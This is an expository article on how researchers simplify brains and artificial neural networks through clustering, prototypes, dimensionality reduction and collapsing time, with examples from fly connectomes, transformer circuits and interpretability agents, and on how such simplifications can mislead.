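# Simplifying brains and neural networks by clustering, dimensionality reduction and collapsing time, and how to tell when the simplification misleads

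## What gets simplified, and what the summary must preserve

Brains and artificial neural networks have far more parts than a person can follow. A human brain contains billions of neurons, and a large language model (the kind of program behind AI chatbots) contains billions of adjustable numbers. To simplify these systems, researchers sort the parts into groups, use one item to represent each group, reduce the activity of hundreds of parts to a few combined measurements, and average over time or leave it out. The result is a *summary*, which may be a curve, a cloud of points on a plane, or a diagram with a dozen labelled boxes.

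Much of what researchers claim to know about brains and neural networks takes the form of simplified summaries, and some of these have misled people. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, warn that a standard method can show structure that is not in the data and miss real structure, because it optimises for one statistical property and readers of the plot usually want to know about something else. To catch such an error, a reader needs to know something about what the analyst started from and what the simplification had to preserve.

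### Two systems and their data

An analysis starts from parts called *components*, which in a brain recording are usually neurons. Neurons emit brief electrical pulses, and an experimenter can use electrodes to count each neuron's pulses in short slices of time while an animal repeats a task. In *Dimensionality reduction beyond neural subspaces with slice tensor component analysis*, Pellegrino, Stein and Cayco-Gajic (2024) analysed a typical recording of 182 neurons in two areas of the primate brain that prepare and drive movement, made during reaches that were either straight or curved around a maze. Each repetition of the reach is a trial. The data form a three-way table of neurons by time points by trials, and each entry is a firing rate.

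Many common methods accept only a two-way table, so analysts lay the trials end to end, with one row per neuron and one column per time point. Pellegrino and colleagues point out that a method applied to this flattened table cannot distinguish a fast change within one trial from a slow change across trials, such as learning.

The second system is the transformer, the design behind most current language models. To predict how a text continues, the model cuts it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the network's *layers* as communicating through a shared channel, the *residual stream*. This stream is the vector at each token position as it runs through the whole network. Every layer takes input from the stream, does a computation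 on it, and adds the result back. Information stays in the stream until a later layer adds its negative. The stream is hundreds of numbers wide in a small model and can reach tens of thousands in a large one. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a *logit*, for every token that could come next.

Each layer has two parts. One is a block of artificial neurons (an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) that works on each position separately. The other part moves information between positions, and it consists of several *attention heads* that run in parallel. At every position a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them short vectors. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones by taking dot products, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. Its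 result at position i is then the weighted sum of the values:

r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

where A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j. The query works roughly like a search term and the key like a label on a drawer. In the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", a head at the last position can give most of its weight to "Mary" and copy that name forward, which raises the logit for "Mary" as the next word.

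The individual numbers in the residual stream are poor components because the axes they lie on have no special status. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, together with all the matrices that connect to it, would not change the model's behaviour. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what goes on inside such networks, therefore often look for *features* instead. These are directions or learned units that respond to some property of the input that a person can describe, such as the text being in Italian.

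Running the model on many prompts and storing what every component does at every position again produces a three-way table, of components by token positions by prompts. Token position is the nearest thing a transformer has to time, since later positions draw on earlier ones but not the reverse. The match is loose because the network also works through its layers in order, and that order lies along the table's component axis. A more important difference is that the language model's table can be complete. The researcher can store every value, reproduce them all on a second run, and change any of them, whereas the neuroscientist has a noisy sample of a few hundred cells.

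The usual steps of simplification shrink different sides of the table.

| Step | What the analyst does | What shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping | Sorts components by some likeness | Nothing yet; each row gets a group label |
| Prototypes | Puts one mean, typical member, equation or verbal label in place of each group | Components: one row per group |
| Projection | Computes a few weighted sums over all the rows | Components: one row per direction |
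| Collapsing time | Averages over time points or trials, or merges token positions | Time or token positions, often trials or prompts as well |

Projection and grouping with prototypes both reduce the number of component rows, but grouping assigns each neuron to one row, while projection spreads its contribution across all of them.

*Tensor component analysis* can greatly reduce the number of values needed to describe a recording. *Initial conditions combine with sensory evidence to induce decision-related dynamics* applies it to recordings from premotor cortex. The method describes a table of N neurons, T time points and K trials using R patterns, each with one weight per neuron, one per time point and one per trial. This replaces N × T × K values with R(N + T + K) weights. With 200 neurons, 100 time points, 100 trials and 12 patterns, two million values become 4,800.

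### Simplify then predict, or predict then simplify

A summary is a many-to-one map that sends several detailed states to the same simple state. *Software in the natural world* (2024) gives a minimal example, in which a map q sends the detailed states a and b to A, and c and d to B. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, similarly describe clustering a network's inputs as a decision to treat all inputs in one cluster as equivalent.

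Maps of this kind are cheap. One could group neurons by the last digit of their serial numbers. What makes a map worth having is that the simple states support predictions of their own, and the usual way to state the requirement is a diagram with two routes from the lower left corner to the upper right:

```
 simple state now   ----- simplified rule ----->   simple state later
        ^                                                 ^
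        |  simplify                                       |  simplify
        |                                                 |
 detailed state now ----- original system ----->   detailed state later
```

An analyst can simplify first and then predict with the simplified rule, or let the original system run and simplify the outcome. The two routes should give the same answer. If F is one step of the original system, G is one step of the simplified rule, and q is the map that simplifies a state, then q(F(x)) must equal G(q(x)) for every detailed state x that matters. *Object oriented models vs. data analysis* (2015) frames the problem as finding G when the system and q are given. Often no such rule exists. When one does, *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) shows that exact agreement at one step carries over to any finite number of steps, provided that q respects the way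 steps combine.

Suppose that in the four-state system, the chance of moving to either c or d is 0.2 from both a and b. Then the chance of moving from A to B is 0.2 whichever state the system is in. But if the chance from b is 0.6, the diagram fails because no single number is right for A. The chance is 0.2 if the system is in a, 0.6 if it is in b, and 0.4 if the two are equally likely. The system's history also starts to matter. If it has stayed in A for a long time, it is probably in a, because it would most likely have left if it had been in b.

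The condition that the first set of numbers meets (all states in a group have the same total chance of moving to each other group) goes by the name of strong lumpability. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) gives the theorem, due to Kemeny and Snell, for systems whose next detailed state depends only on the present one: the simple states form a process of the same memoryless kind, from every starting distribution, if and only if the grouping is strongly lumpable. This suggests a symptom to look for in practice. If a summary of neural activity predicts the future much better once the analyst adds its past, the map may have merged states that behave differently. (Or the electrodes missed part of the system, which looks the same from outside.)

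For a language model, the lower arrow can be the rest of the computation, from some layer to the output. A prediction from the simplified internal state should then match the full model's output.

### Faithful to what?

Summaries of real brains and language models seldom match the system exactly, so researchers ask how close the match is. This closeness is called *faithfulness*, and researchers who report it need to specify the measure, the set of inputs and the set of *interventions* they used. In an intervention, the researcher sets a component to a chosen value and observes what changes downstream. Researchers mostly use two kinds of intervention.

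*Ablation* removes a component's contribution. In a network, the researcher replaces the component's activity with zero or with its average over a set of prompts. In an animal, the experimenter cuts or blocks a nerve. If the behaviour breaks, it depended on the component.

*Patching* replaces a component's value with the value it had on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves one component's activity, and writes it into the Colosseum run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark. The comparison doesn't test for anything the two prompts share, such as being in English.

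*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows how much these choices matter by re-examining some well-known summaries of language models. Each summary was a *circuit*, the subset of a network's components and connections that researchers consider responsible for a given behaviour. The best-studied circuit accounts for how GPT-2, an early language model, completes sentences like the one about John, Mary and the flowers. Its discoverers tested it by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how far the right name's logit exceeded the wrong one's. With the circuit alone, the difference was 87% of the full model's.

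Miller and colleagues changed details of that test. When they ablated connections instead of whole components, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than did the model it was meant to describe. Patching in values from other prompts gave lower scores than patching in averages. The score also depended on the order of the names in the sentence and on whether they averaged before or after taking percentages. Scores for single prompts varied widely around the average, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. A figure of 87% is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the procedure that produced it.

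Two tests can disagree about what belongs to a circuit even when there is no doubt about how the model works, which makes it hard to maintain that a true circuit exists and some of the tests measure it badly. One example is a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes at each position the share of earlier characters that are an "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every prompt. Patching in the value from another prompt therefore changes nothing, so by that test the connection is not part of the circuit, but setting the value to zero makes the computation fail, so by that test it is. Miller and colleagues conclude that the intervention partly defines the task. For the names sentence, zeros suit a researcher who wants to include how the model comes to produce a name at all, and averages suit one who takes that for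 granted and asks how it produces the right one.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result applies to the prompts used in the experiment and doesn't establish how the model behaves on others.

A summary can describe a circuit's normal behavior well without predicting how the circuit responds to an intervention. The sea slug *Tritonia diomedea* escapes from danger by flexing its whole body several times, in a rhythm generated by three types of neuron. The summary "this circuit produces about six bursts, one for each flexion" describes intact animals fairly well. For *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility*, Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz (2014) disconnected a nerve that links two parts of the circuit. The rhythm fell from six bursts to two in one animal's isolated brain, but only from six to five in another's. Across 34 preparations,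 the spread in the number of bursts relative to the mean rose from 0.16 to 0.47.

The slugs already differed before the injury in how one neuron of the circuit acts on another. While the nerve was intact, the strength of that effect had no detectable relation to the number of bursts. After the nerve was disconnected, it accounted for about half of the variation between animals (R² = 0.53). Sakurai and colleagues also artificially strengthened and weakened the inhibitory part of the connection, which changed how badly the lesion hurt the rhythm without affecting normal operation. The summary therefore omits a cause of the outcome, and watching healthy slugs swim would not have revealed the omission. Because the summary gives the same forecast for every animal, it cannot predict which ones will cope with the damage.

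Similarly, when researchers ablate an attention head that copies a name in the language model GPT-2, other heads that had contributed little take over part of its job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A summary based only on runs without ablation would probably leave them out.

### How coarse should the description be?

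The most obvious reason to simplify is that people can take in only so much. The philosopher Chirimuuta (2024) argues in *Evaluating Neural Representations* that judging what neuroscientific results mean requires seeing how the brain's complexity pushes scientists towards methods that drastically reduce it. Pictures have to be simpler still, because intuition usually needs three dimensions or fewer, as Offert (2017) observes in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*. Another reason is noise. In the reaching data, activity averaged over trials matched the path of the hand closely, while activity on single trials matched it poorly. Some analyses also require too much computation at full detail. The number of separate paths through a transformer grows exponentially with its number of layers, which, according to Miller and colleagues, often makes the most rigorous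 tests of a circuit infeasible.

The reasons above are all about convenience, but there are other reasons to describe a system coarsely. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* reviews many studies in which circuits with different synapse strengths, ion channels and even wiring produce similar rhythms. A synapse-by-synapse account of one animal's rhythm may therefore be false of another animal, and what the two share is visible only in a coarser description. When both routes through the two-route diagram give the same result, extra detail also adds nothing to a forecast of the simple states. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who treat explanation as a form of compression, argue that without some demand for simplicity a network could serve as its own explanation, which would be perfectly accurate but useless. They describe a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, where the explanations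 worth having are those that can't improve in one respect without getting worse in the other.

That defence is strong for the undisturbed system but weaker as a general rule, because the sea slugs, too, produced similar behaviour from different parts. Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020), in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, also found that some circuits in a large family of models behaved alike but responded very differently when the researchers altered the properties of individual neurons.

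Detail can also matter when nothing is damaged. Pellegrino and colleagues suspected that irrelevant variability was hiding the hand's movement on single trials, so they used a common method of removing noise, fitting a 12-component approximation to the flattened table. Their estimates of the movement got worse because some of what the approximation discarded as noise was information about the hand. A different 12-component approximation, which kept time and trials as separate sides of the table, did better, so the number of components alone did not explain the poor result.

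In language models, the detail a summary must preserve can be as fine as a single weight, one of the numbers set by training. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, open models with roughly one and seven billion weights, depend critically on a handful of them. A summary in terms of layers or heads would miss these weights. In two other models, however, zeroing the weights of largest magnitude had no effect on any of three measures, and a weight's magnitude was a poor guide to whether a model can do without it.

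## Sorting components into groups

To sort components into groups, an analyst has to decide what makes two components alike, which clustering algorithm to use, and how many groups to keep. Different choices often give different groups from the same data. Clustering algorithms also return groups when the data contain none, so finding twelve clusters is weak evidence that the components fall into twelve distinct groups.

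### What makes two components alike

Wiring is the obvious basis where a complete map of it exists. Such a map, a *connectome*, records every neuron in a piece of brain and every synapse, the contact point at which one neuron signals to another. Matsliah, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system*, used the connectome of a fruit fly to sort about 38,500 neurons in one optic lobe, the part of the brain that processes vision. They described each neuron by the number of synapses it makes onto each type of neuron and the number it receives from each type. With 227 types, the description is a list of 454 numbers. They compared lists x and y by the weighted Jaccard distance:

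d(x, y) = 1 − Σ_t min(x_t, y_t) / Σ_t max(x_t, y_t)

If one neuron makes 30 synapses onto type P and 10 onto type Q, and another makes 20 onto each, the smaller counts for each type add up to 30 and the larger counts to 50, so the distance is 1 − 30/50 = 0.4. This method is circular, because the lists require synapses to be counted by type before the types exist. Matsliah and colleagues started from types that human analysts had defined by shape, clustered the neurons, split or merged types to match the clusters, recomputed the lists and repeated the process.

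Components can also be grouped by their activity. In *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, Watanabe (2018) grouped the hidden units (those between input and output) of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Watanabe described each unit by its correlation with every input pixel and every output. Two units had the same role if their correlations were identical or exactly opposite, so Watanabe flipped signs before clustering to put opposite units in the same group.

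Analysts can also group components by their causal effects. Two attention heads are similar in this sense if ablating or patching them changes the output in the same way, or if swapping them barely changes it. Another method is to describe what each component does and group the descriptions, which is quick but makes the groups depend on how the analyst interpreted the data.

Grouping neurons by shape and by wiring can give different results. The six fly neurons of type AOTU063 in each hemisphere form one group by shape but two by wiring. Cells of type TmY14, in contrast, come in two shapes but have nearly the same wiring. Most send a long branch into the central brain, but in some the branch turns back and ends in the optic lobe. This makes little difference to the wiring because the branch carries few synapses.

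### From likeness to groups

The *k-means* algorithm works on components described by lists of numbers, which it treats as points in space. Given a number of clusters k, it looks for the assignment that minimises

J = Σ_m Σ_{i in C_m} ‖v_i − μ_m‖²

where v_i is the point for component i, C_m is the m-th cluster and μ_m is the mean of its points. J is the total squared distance from the points to the centres of their clusters. The algorithm starts from k guessed centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. No step can raise J, but the end point depends on the guesses and may not be the lowest J possible. Analysts therefore run the algorithm from several random starts and keep the best result.

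*Hierarchical clustering* builds a tree. It starts with every component in a cluster of its own and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one remains. In Ward's method, which Watanabe used, the closest pair is the one whose merger adds least to J:

ΔJ = (|A| |B| / (|A| + |B|)) ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of components in the two clusters. At equal distance, merging two large clusters costs more than merging two small ones.

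*Spectral clustering* starts from links between components. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turned trained networks into graphs in which the strength of a link is the absolute value of the weight between two neurons. Their measure of a good division is the *normalised cut*:

n-cut(X_1, …, X_k) = Σ_i W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i)

W(X_i, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave group i, and vol(X_i) adds up the strengths of all links of all neurons in the group. Each term is therefore the share of a group's link strength that leads out of it. Without the denominator, the cheapest cut would often snip off a single weakly connected neuron. (It can still go wrong. Filan and colleagues occasionally got scores near zero because a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest, and they retrained those networks.)

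Finding the best division exactly is infeasible for large networks, so spectral clustering solves an easier problem. It gives each neuron k values, chosen to differ as little as possible between strongly linked neurons. These values come from the first k eigenvectors of a matrix called the normalised Laplacian. Spectral clustering then runs k-means on the neurons, using their values as coordinates.

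The normalised cut groups neurons that connect strongly to each other, whereas a fly cell type groups neurons that have the same kinds of partner. For example, about 800 L1 cells, roughly one for each facet of the eye, pass signals to about 800 Mi1 cells. A normalised cut would tend to put an L1 cell with its own Mi1 partner instead of with the other L1 cells. Saying that neurons were grouped "by wiring" therefore doesn't tell a reader whether they connect strongly to each other or merely have similar roles.

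None of these algorithms determines how many groups there should be. The lowest possible J falls as k grows and reaches zero when every component has its own cluster, and a tree can be cut into any number of clusters from one upwards. Watanabe had no criterion for the best number and plotted 4, 8 and 16 clusters of the digit network because more would have been hard to read. Matsliah and colleagues clustered their 227 types into 16 broader sets, which they interpreted as possible subsystems for motion, colour and so on. They warn that a different threshold gives a different number of sets, and suggest that some readers may prefer to use the distances themselves.

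Some algorithms choose the number of clusters automatically, but the result still depends on how the algorithm makes that choice. Zhao and Plaza (2014), in *Automatic Neuron Type Identification by Neurite Localization in the Drosophila Medulla*, used one to cluster 379 fly neurons by the positions of their branches. It found 51 clusters, while experts had distinguished 89 types. Of those types, 33 had only one member in the sample, and the algorithm tended to merge the rare types into larger clusters.

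### When grouping loses nothing

Grouping does no harm to a forecast if the total activity of each group depends only on the earlier totals of the groups. For a linear network one can say exactly when that holds. Let x_j be the activity of unit j and W_ij the weight from unit j to unit i, so that

x_i(next) = Σ_j W_ij x_j(now)

Write X_B for the total activity of group B. Adding up the equation over the members of B gives

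X_B(next) = Σ_j s_B(j) x_j(now), where s_B(j) = Σ_{i in B} W_ij

Here s_B(j) is the total weight that unit j sends to group B. If all units in a group A send the same total, c_BA, and the same is true of every other group, the individual units drop out:

X_B(next) = Σ_A c_BA X_A(now)

The converse also holds. Suppose two units in A have different total weights to B. Whether only the first unit has activity 1 or only the second does, with all others at 0, the group totals are the same, but B's next total differs. No rule that uses only group totals can therefore give the correct result in both cases. This is the same condition as lumpability, with weights in place of the chances of moving between states.

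Suppose unit 1 sends 0.5 to the first member of group B and 0.1 to the second, while unit 2 sends 0.1 and 0.5. Their individual connections differ, but each unit sends 0.6 in total. A single link of 0.6 between the groups therefore gives the exact total input to B for any mixture of activity in the two units, though it doesn't show which member of B is active.

If unit 2 instead sends a total of −0.6, the average link is zero, and a diagram drawn from averages has no arrow from A to B. When both units are equally active, their effects on B's total cancel, as the diagram implies. But driving unit 1 alone raises that total by 0.6 times unit 1's activity. The error appears only when the two units' activities differ, which may never happen on the inputs the analyst used to build the summary.

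The analyst may not have to split the group. If the summary tracks x_1 − x_2 instead of x_1 + x_2, the effect on B is 0.6 times that difference, and this link is exact again. Watanabe's sign flipping is likewise harmless if the flipped sign also enters the group's activity. Filan and colleagues used absolute values, which discard the sign, so their graph treats a unit that excites a group the same as one that inhibits it equally strongly.

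Real neurons and most artificial units are not linear, so equal totals are no longer enough. In a nonlinear version of the first example, each member of B responds only by the amount that its input exceeds 0.3. If units 1 and 2 both have an activity of 1, each member of B receives 0.6 and responds with 0.3, for a total of 0.6. If unit 1 has an activity of 2 and unit 2 is silent, the members receive 1.0 and 0.2, so only the first responds, and the total is 0.7. Group A's total activity is 2 in both cases, so it does not determine group B's total response.

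The fly types should come fairly close to meeting the linear condition, because the lists of Matsliah and colleagues include the relevant totals, which are the numbers of synapses a neuron makes onto each type, regardless of which members it contacts. However, synapse counts don't show whether a connection excites or inhibits. Other groupings have different aims. In *Coarse-graining and criticality in the human connectome*, Kora and Simon (2023) reduced maps of connections between 104 human brain regions to between 10 and 14 groups. They put strongly connected regions together and added up the links between groups, which does nothing to equalise what the members of a group send out. In simulations, the small networks showed the same qualitative behaviour as the large ones, but less markedly. Kora and Simon used this inexact grouping sensibly, forming a hypothesis from the small networks about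 how the transition points of two models are related and then checking it on the original networks.

### Cell types in the fly brain

Grouping neurons into 227 types shrinks the optic lobe's table of possible connections from 38,500 by 38,500 to 227 by 227. In the resulting wiring diagram, each box stands for a type and each arrow for all the synapses from one type onto another. Even this is too dense to draw in full, so Matsliah and colleagues show only the strongest input and the strongest output of each type, which can leave out important connections. For example, the type T2 responds both when a spot brightens and when it darkens. Its signal for brightening comes from the type L5, its second-strongest input, so the diagram omits that connection.

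Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, sorted 131,811 neurons across a fly's whole brain into 8,453 types. They also tested an earlier catalogue of 5,235 types from the *hemibrain*, a connectome of about half of another fly's brain. Those types were based on shape, and most had been proposed from a single hemisphere. Schlegel and colleagues treated each type as a prediction that the same group of cells would appear in both hemispheres of the new brain. They estimate that 99% of the individual hemibrain neurons had a close lookalike in the new brain, but only 56% of the types reappeared unambiguously. Another 13% could be matched after merging or splitting. About a third could not be matched, often because several neighbouring types were so similar that the boundaries between them were unclear.

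When in doubt, the hemibrain researchers split neurons into separate types, reasoning that somebody could merge them later. Merging was often not enough to correct the types. Schlegel and colleagues retyped 897 neurons from a navigation centre without using the old labels and got 114 types instead of 146. A third of the new types combined neurons from several old types, which themselves had to be split. With data from only one animal, even experts had struggled to tell differences between types from differences between individual cells.

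Schlegel and colleagues therefore built replication into their definition of a cell type by requiring each member to resemble a group in another brain more closely than it resembles any other neuron in its own. They cluster the neurons of three hemispheres together and take the smallest clusters that contain roughly equal numbers from each. The data then determine the number of groups, so nobody has to pick a threshold. These types can also change as data accumulate. When the researchers added a third hemisphere, 70% of the types they had defined from two remained with at most minor edits. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* has since catalogued the optic lobe neurons of a male fly, which provides another brain for comparison.

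Finding a second copy of a neuron can also keep researchers from discarding a valid type. Matsliah and colleagues dismissed one odd-looking neuron as an accident of development until they found its counterpart in the other optic lobe.

Connections between cell types can be similar in two flies even when the typical cell of a type differs. Kenyon cells help the fly remember smells, and one type of them is almost twice as numerous in the newer connectome as in the hemibrain. Yet that type receives about 45% of all synapses onto Kenyon cells in both brains, because each cell in the larger population receives fewer synapses. Cells of this type in the newer connectome also receive fewer than six kinds of smell input on average, compared with nearly nine in the hemibrain.

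Neuroscientists disagree about whether neurons in the mammalian cortex fall into discrete types. Some think they do, while others think properties such as gene activity and shape vary continuously, at least within broad families, and any finer boundary is a convention. Clustering alone cannot settle this, because the algorithms divide continuous data as readily as they separate distinct groups. Schlegel and colleagues note that molecular atlases of the mouse contain up to 5,000 clusters, but that their makers have not yet tried to identify the finest units that recur across individuals. The few mammalian catalogues confirmed by several kinds of data, such as those for the retina or motor cortex, contain on the order of a hundred types. Comparing animals would help, because discrete types should keep reappearing as researchers add animals, whereas fine boundaries drawn through continuous variation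 should shift.

### Attention heads, grouped by people and by agents

Interpretability researchers sort attention heads in a similar spirit. The GPT-2 circuit that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" has 26 heads, which its discoverers sorted into seven classes according to where the heads attend and what patching them does. One class detects directly that "John" occurs twice, and two others detect it by a longer route. A fourth class uses this information to steer later heads away from "John". The *name movers* then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the end of the sentence, another class works against them, and the backup heads make up the seventh. (Features found by tracing a model on one prompt get similar treatment, and their hand-made groups go by the name of supernodes.)

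Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) automated the sorting in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. An agent built on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 studied each component of a circuit separately, running patching and other experiments and designing new prompts until it arrived at a description. Claude then grouped the descriptions without further experiments. The researchers ran the system on six published circuit analyses and scored its groups and descriptions against the human ones. They also tried a simpler version, in which the model interpreted a fixed batch of experimental results in one pass. Both versions came fairly close to the human analyses, and the one-pass version did about as well as the agent.

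Agreement with human groups was a poor measure, partly because some of the human labels are doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but on 150 samples of ordinary text the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that rejects the label loses marks. Scoring only the final answer also gives no credit for testing a hypothesis on new prompts, which the agent did and the one-pass version could not.

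A worse problem is that the model may have learned the answer in training. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about GPT-2's name circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the heads and their functions. To find out how much this mattered, they mixed scrambled values into the experimental results. Performance changed little until the scrambled share passed about 70%, then dropped sharply. The drop means that Claude was using the experimental results. Performance may have held up until then because Claude filled the gaps from memory, or because the results were still readable through the noise.

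Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human labels. They exchange the query and key weights of two heads, which determine where a head attends, and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. They do the same with the weights that determine what a head writes to the residual stream, and average the two changes to get a distance between the heads. Heads that do the same job should be interchangeable and therefore close together. A *silhouette score* compares a head's average distance to the rest of its own group, a, with its average distance to the nearest other group, b:

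s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when a head is closer to its own group. Haklay and colleagues found the following scores, averaged over all heads in a circuit.

| Circuit | Random groups | Human groups | Agent's groups (mean over runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
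| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The human-made groups scored better than random ones in every circuit, so the classes capture something, but they are much less distinct than labelled boxes in a diagram suggest. In the coloured-objects circuit, a head is hardly more interchangeable with members of its own class than with those of the nearest other class. A class with a low score could still be valid, because two heads could do the same job while reading and writing along different directions in the residual stream. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept.

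The same algorithms can sort inputs instead of components. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) ran k-means separately on the activations at several layers and described each input by the sequence of clusters it falls into. One of their networks had learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures where cats usually had a red patch and dogs a blue one. Almost all of 10,000 pictures followed one of three paths. The path with most of the dogs held 4,578 pictures, including 52 of cats. All but two of the 4,578 had a blue patch, so at least 50 of the cats did. When the researchers randomised the colours, the network's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54%, which confirms that it relied on the patch.

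Kroeger and Bindschaedler chose the number of clusters per layer by increasing it until the paths stopped getting better at predicting the network's output. Adding more clusters soon makes the description too complicated to be a useful simplification, because the number of possible paths is the product of the number of clusters in each layer. The cat-and-dog network had 2, 2, 2 and 3 clusters in four layers, which allows 24 paths, while ten clusters in each layer would allow 10,000.

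### Checking that the groups are real

When k-means with k = 2 is run on a large sample of numbers from a single bell curve, it splits them near the middle, and J, the sum of squared distances to the cluster means, is about 64% lower than with one cluster. A reader told that two clusters account for 64% of the variance would probably picture two separate populations, although the data contain only one.

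A clustering can be checked by running the same algorithm on surrogate data, which keep chosen statistics of the real data but lack the structure in question. Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained network 50 times, which preserves the set of weights but destroys their arrangement, and clustered the shuffled networks. Their main experiments used 12 clusters. Dividing a network at random into 12 equal groups gives a normalised cut of about 11, but the algorithm reached 10.2 to 10.4 on small untrained networks, so it finds better-than-random divisions even when the weights are random.

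The shuffles changed the conclusions. Penalising large weights during training lowered the normalised cut of small, unpruned networks, but made them less clusterable relative to their own shuffles. Small networks trained with *dropout*, which switches off random neurons during training, often beat all 50 shuffles. Medium-sized image classifiers usually did not, unless training combined dropout with the removal of small weights. Six larger image classifiers reliably beat 99 of 100 shuffles. These results show that the arrangement of weights in those networks was not random. They don't establish that the clusters do different jobs, which takes a separate test. (Fifty shuffles also cannot support a p-value below 1/51, or about 0.02, however strong the structure is.)

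Real groups should also survive small changes in the analysis. An analyst can rerun the algorithm with other random seeds, leave out part of the data or add noise, then compare the results using the *adjusted Rand index*. This index measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of items belongs together, rescaled so that chance agreement scores 0 and identical groupings score 1. Filan and colleagues found clustering less stable in the larger classifiers and raised the number of random starts from 10 to 100.

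*Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025) tested popular clustering algorithms on tables of data such as word counts and chemical measurements, with 100 repeats. No algorithm was the most stable on every dataset. Agreement between different algorithms on the same data was mostly about 0.5, so two careful analysts could easily report different groups.

A stable grouping can still be wrong. On one breast-cancer dataset, Gan and colleagues used dimensionality reduction and then computed clusters that were moderately stable but scored zero for accuracy against the known classes. The two halves of the bell curve would also pass a stability test easily, because every new sample splits near the same point.

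Another common error is to test groups for a difference on the same data that defined them. If 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve are split into a low half and a high half, the means of the halves differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. A t-test gives a value of around 13, where anything above 2 usually counts as significant, but the split itself guaranteed that result. Matsliah and colleagues ran a check with a milder form of this problem. They reassigned each neuron to the nearest cluster and found that almost all returned to their own. A finished k-means solution is guaranteed to pass that check, so their other evidence, such as recurrence in the second optic lobe, is stronger.

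Testing whether groups differ requires data that were not used to assign components to them. Holding back some of the components does not meet this requirement if the analyst then assigns them to groups by the same measurement being tested. One can instead cluster neurons by their activity on half of the trials and compare the groups on the other half, or cluster by wiring and compare activity. A difference that passes such a test shows only that the groups differ on average, as the tall and short halves of any population do. Showing that the groups are separate types also requires evidence of a gap between them, such as fewer intermediate cells than in surrogate data drawn from one broad population.

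## Replacing each group with one representative

After sorting components into groups, an analyst usually reasons about one representative of each group, called the *prototype*. It can be an average, a real member, an equation, a small set of examples or a verbal label. Every kind of prototype discards some information about the group, and some prototypes behave in a way that no member does.

| Prototype | What it keeps | What it drops |
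|---|---|---|
| Mean | The centre of the group, and totals | Spread, correlations, rare members; opposite signs cancel |
| Most central real member | A combination of values that really occurs | Spread, rare members |
| Population equation | The average response of the group to its input | Differences between members, often fluctuations |
| Top-activating examples | The inputs that drive a unit hardest | Weak and negative responses |
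| Verbal label | A theme that people can reason with | Strength, sign, exceptions |

The mean is the right choice when only a group's total activity matters, as in the linear network whose units all send the same total weight. Averaging members that act in opposite directions, like the units with weights of 0.6 and −0.6, is a poor choice because their effects cancel.

The *medoid* is the group member with the smallest total distance to all the others. Because it is a real member, its values are certain to work together, whereas a mean's values might not.

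### Why a mean can fall outside its group

Suppose a neuron works when the product of two of its properties, g1 and g2, is 1, and fails otherwise. One neuron has the values (0.25, 4) and another has (4, 0.25), so both work. Their mean is (2.125, 2.125), which has a product of about 4.5, so a neuron with those values fails.

The size of the error follows from a general identity:

mean(g1) × mean(g2) = mean(g1 g2) − cov(g1, g2)

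The separate means give the wrong result because they leave out how the two properties vary together. The covariance, cov(g1, g2), measures this as the average product of the two properties' deviations from their means. Here it is −1.875 × 1.875, or about −3.5, because one value is high whenever the other is low. The average of g1 × g2 is 1, and subtracting the covariance from it gives the product of the separate means, 1 + 3.5 = 4.5.

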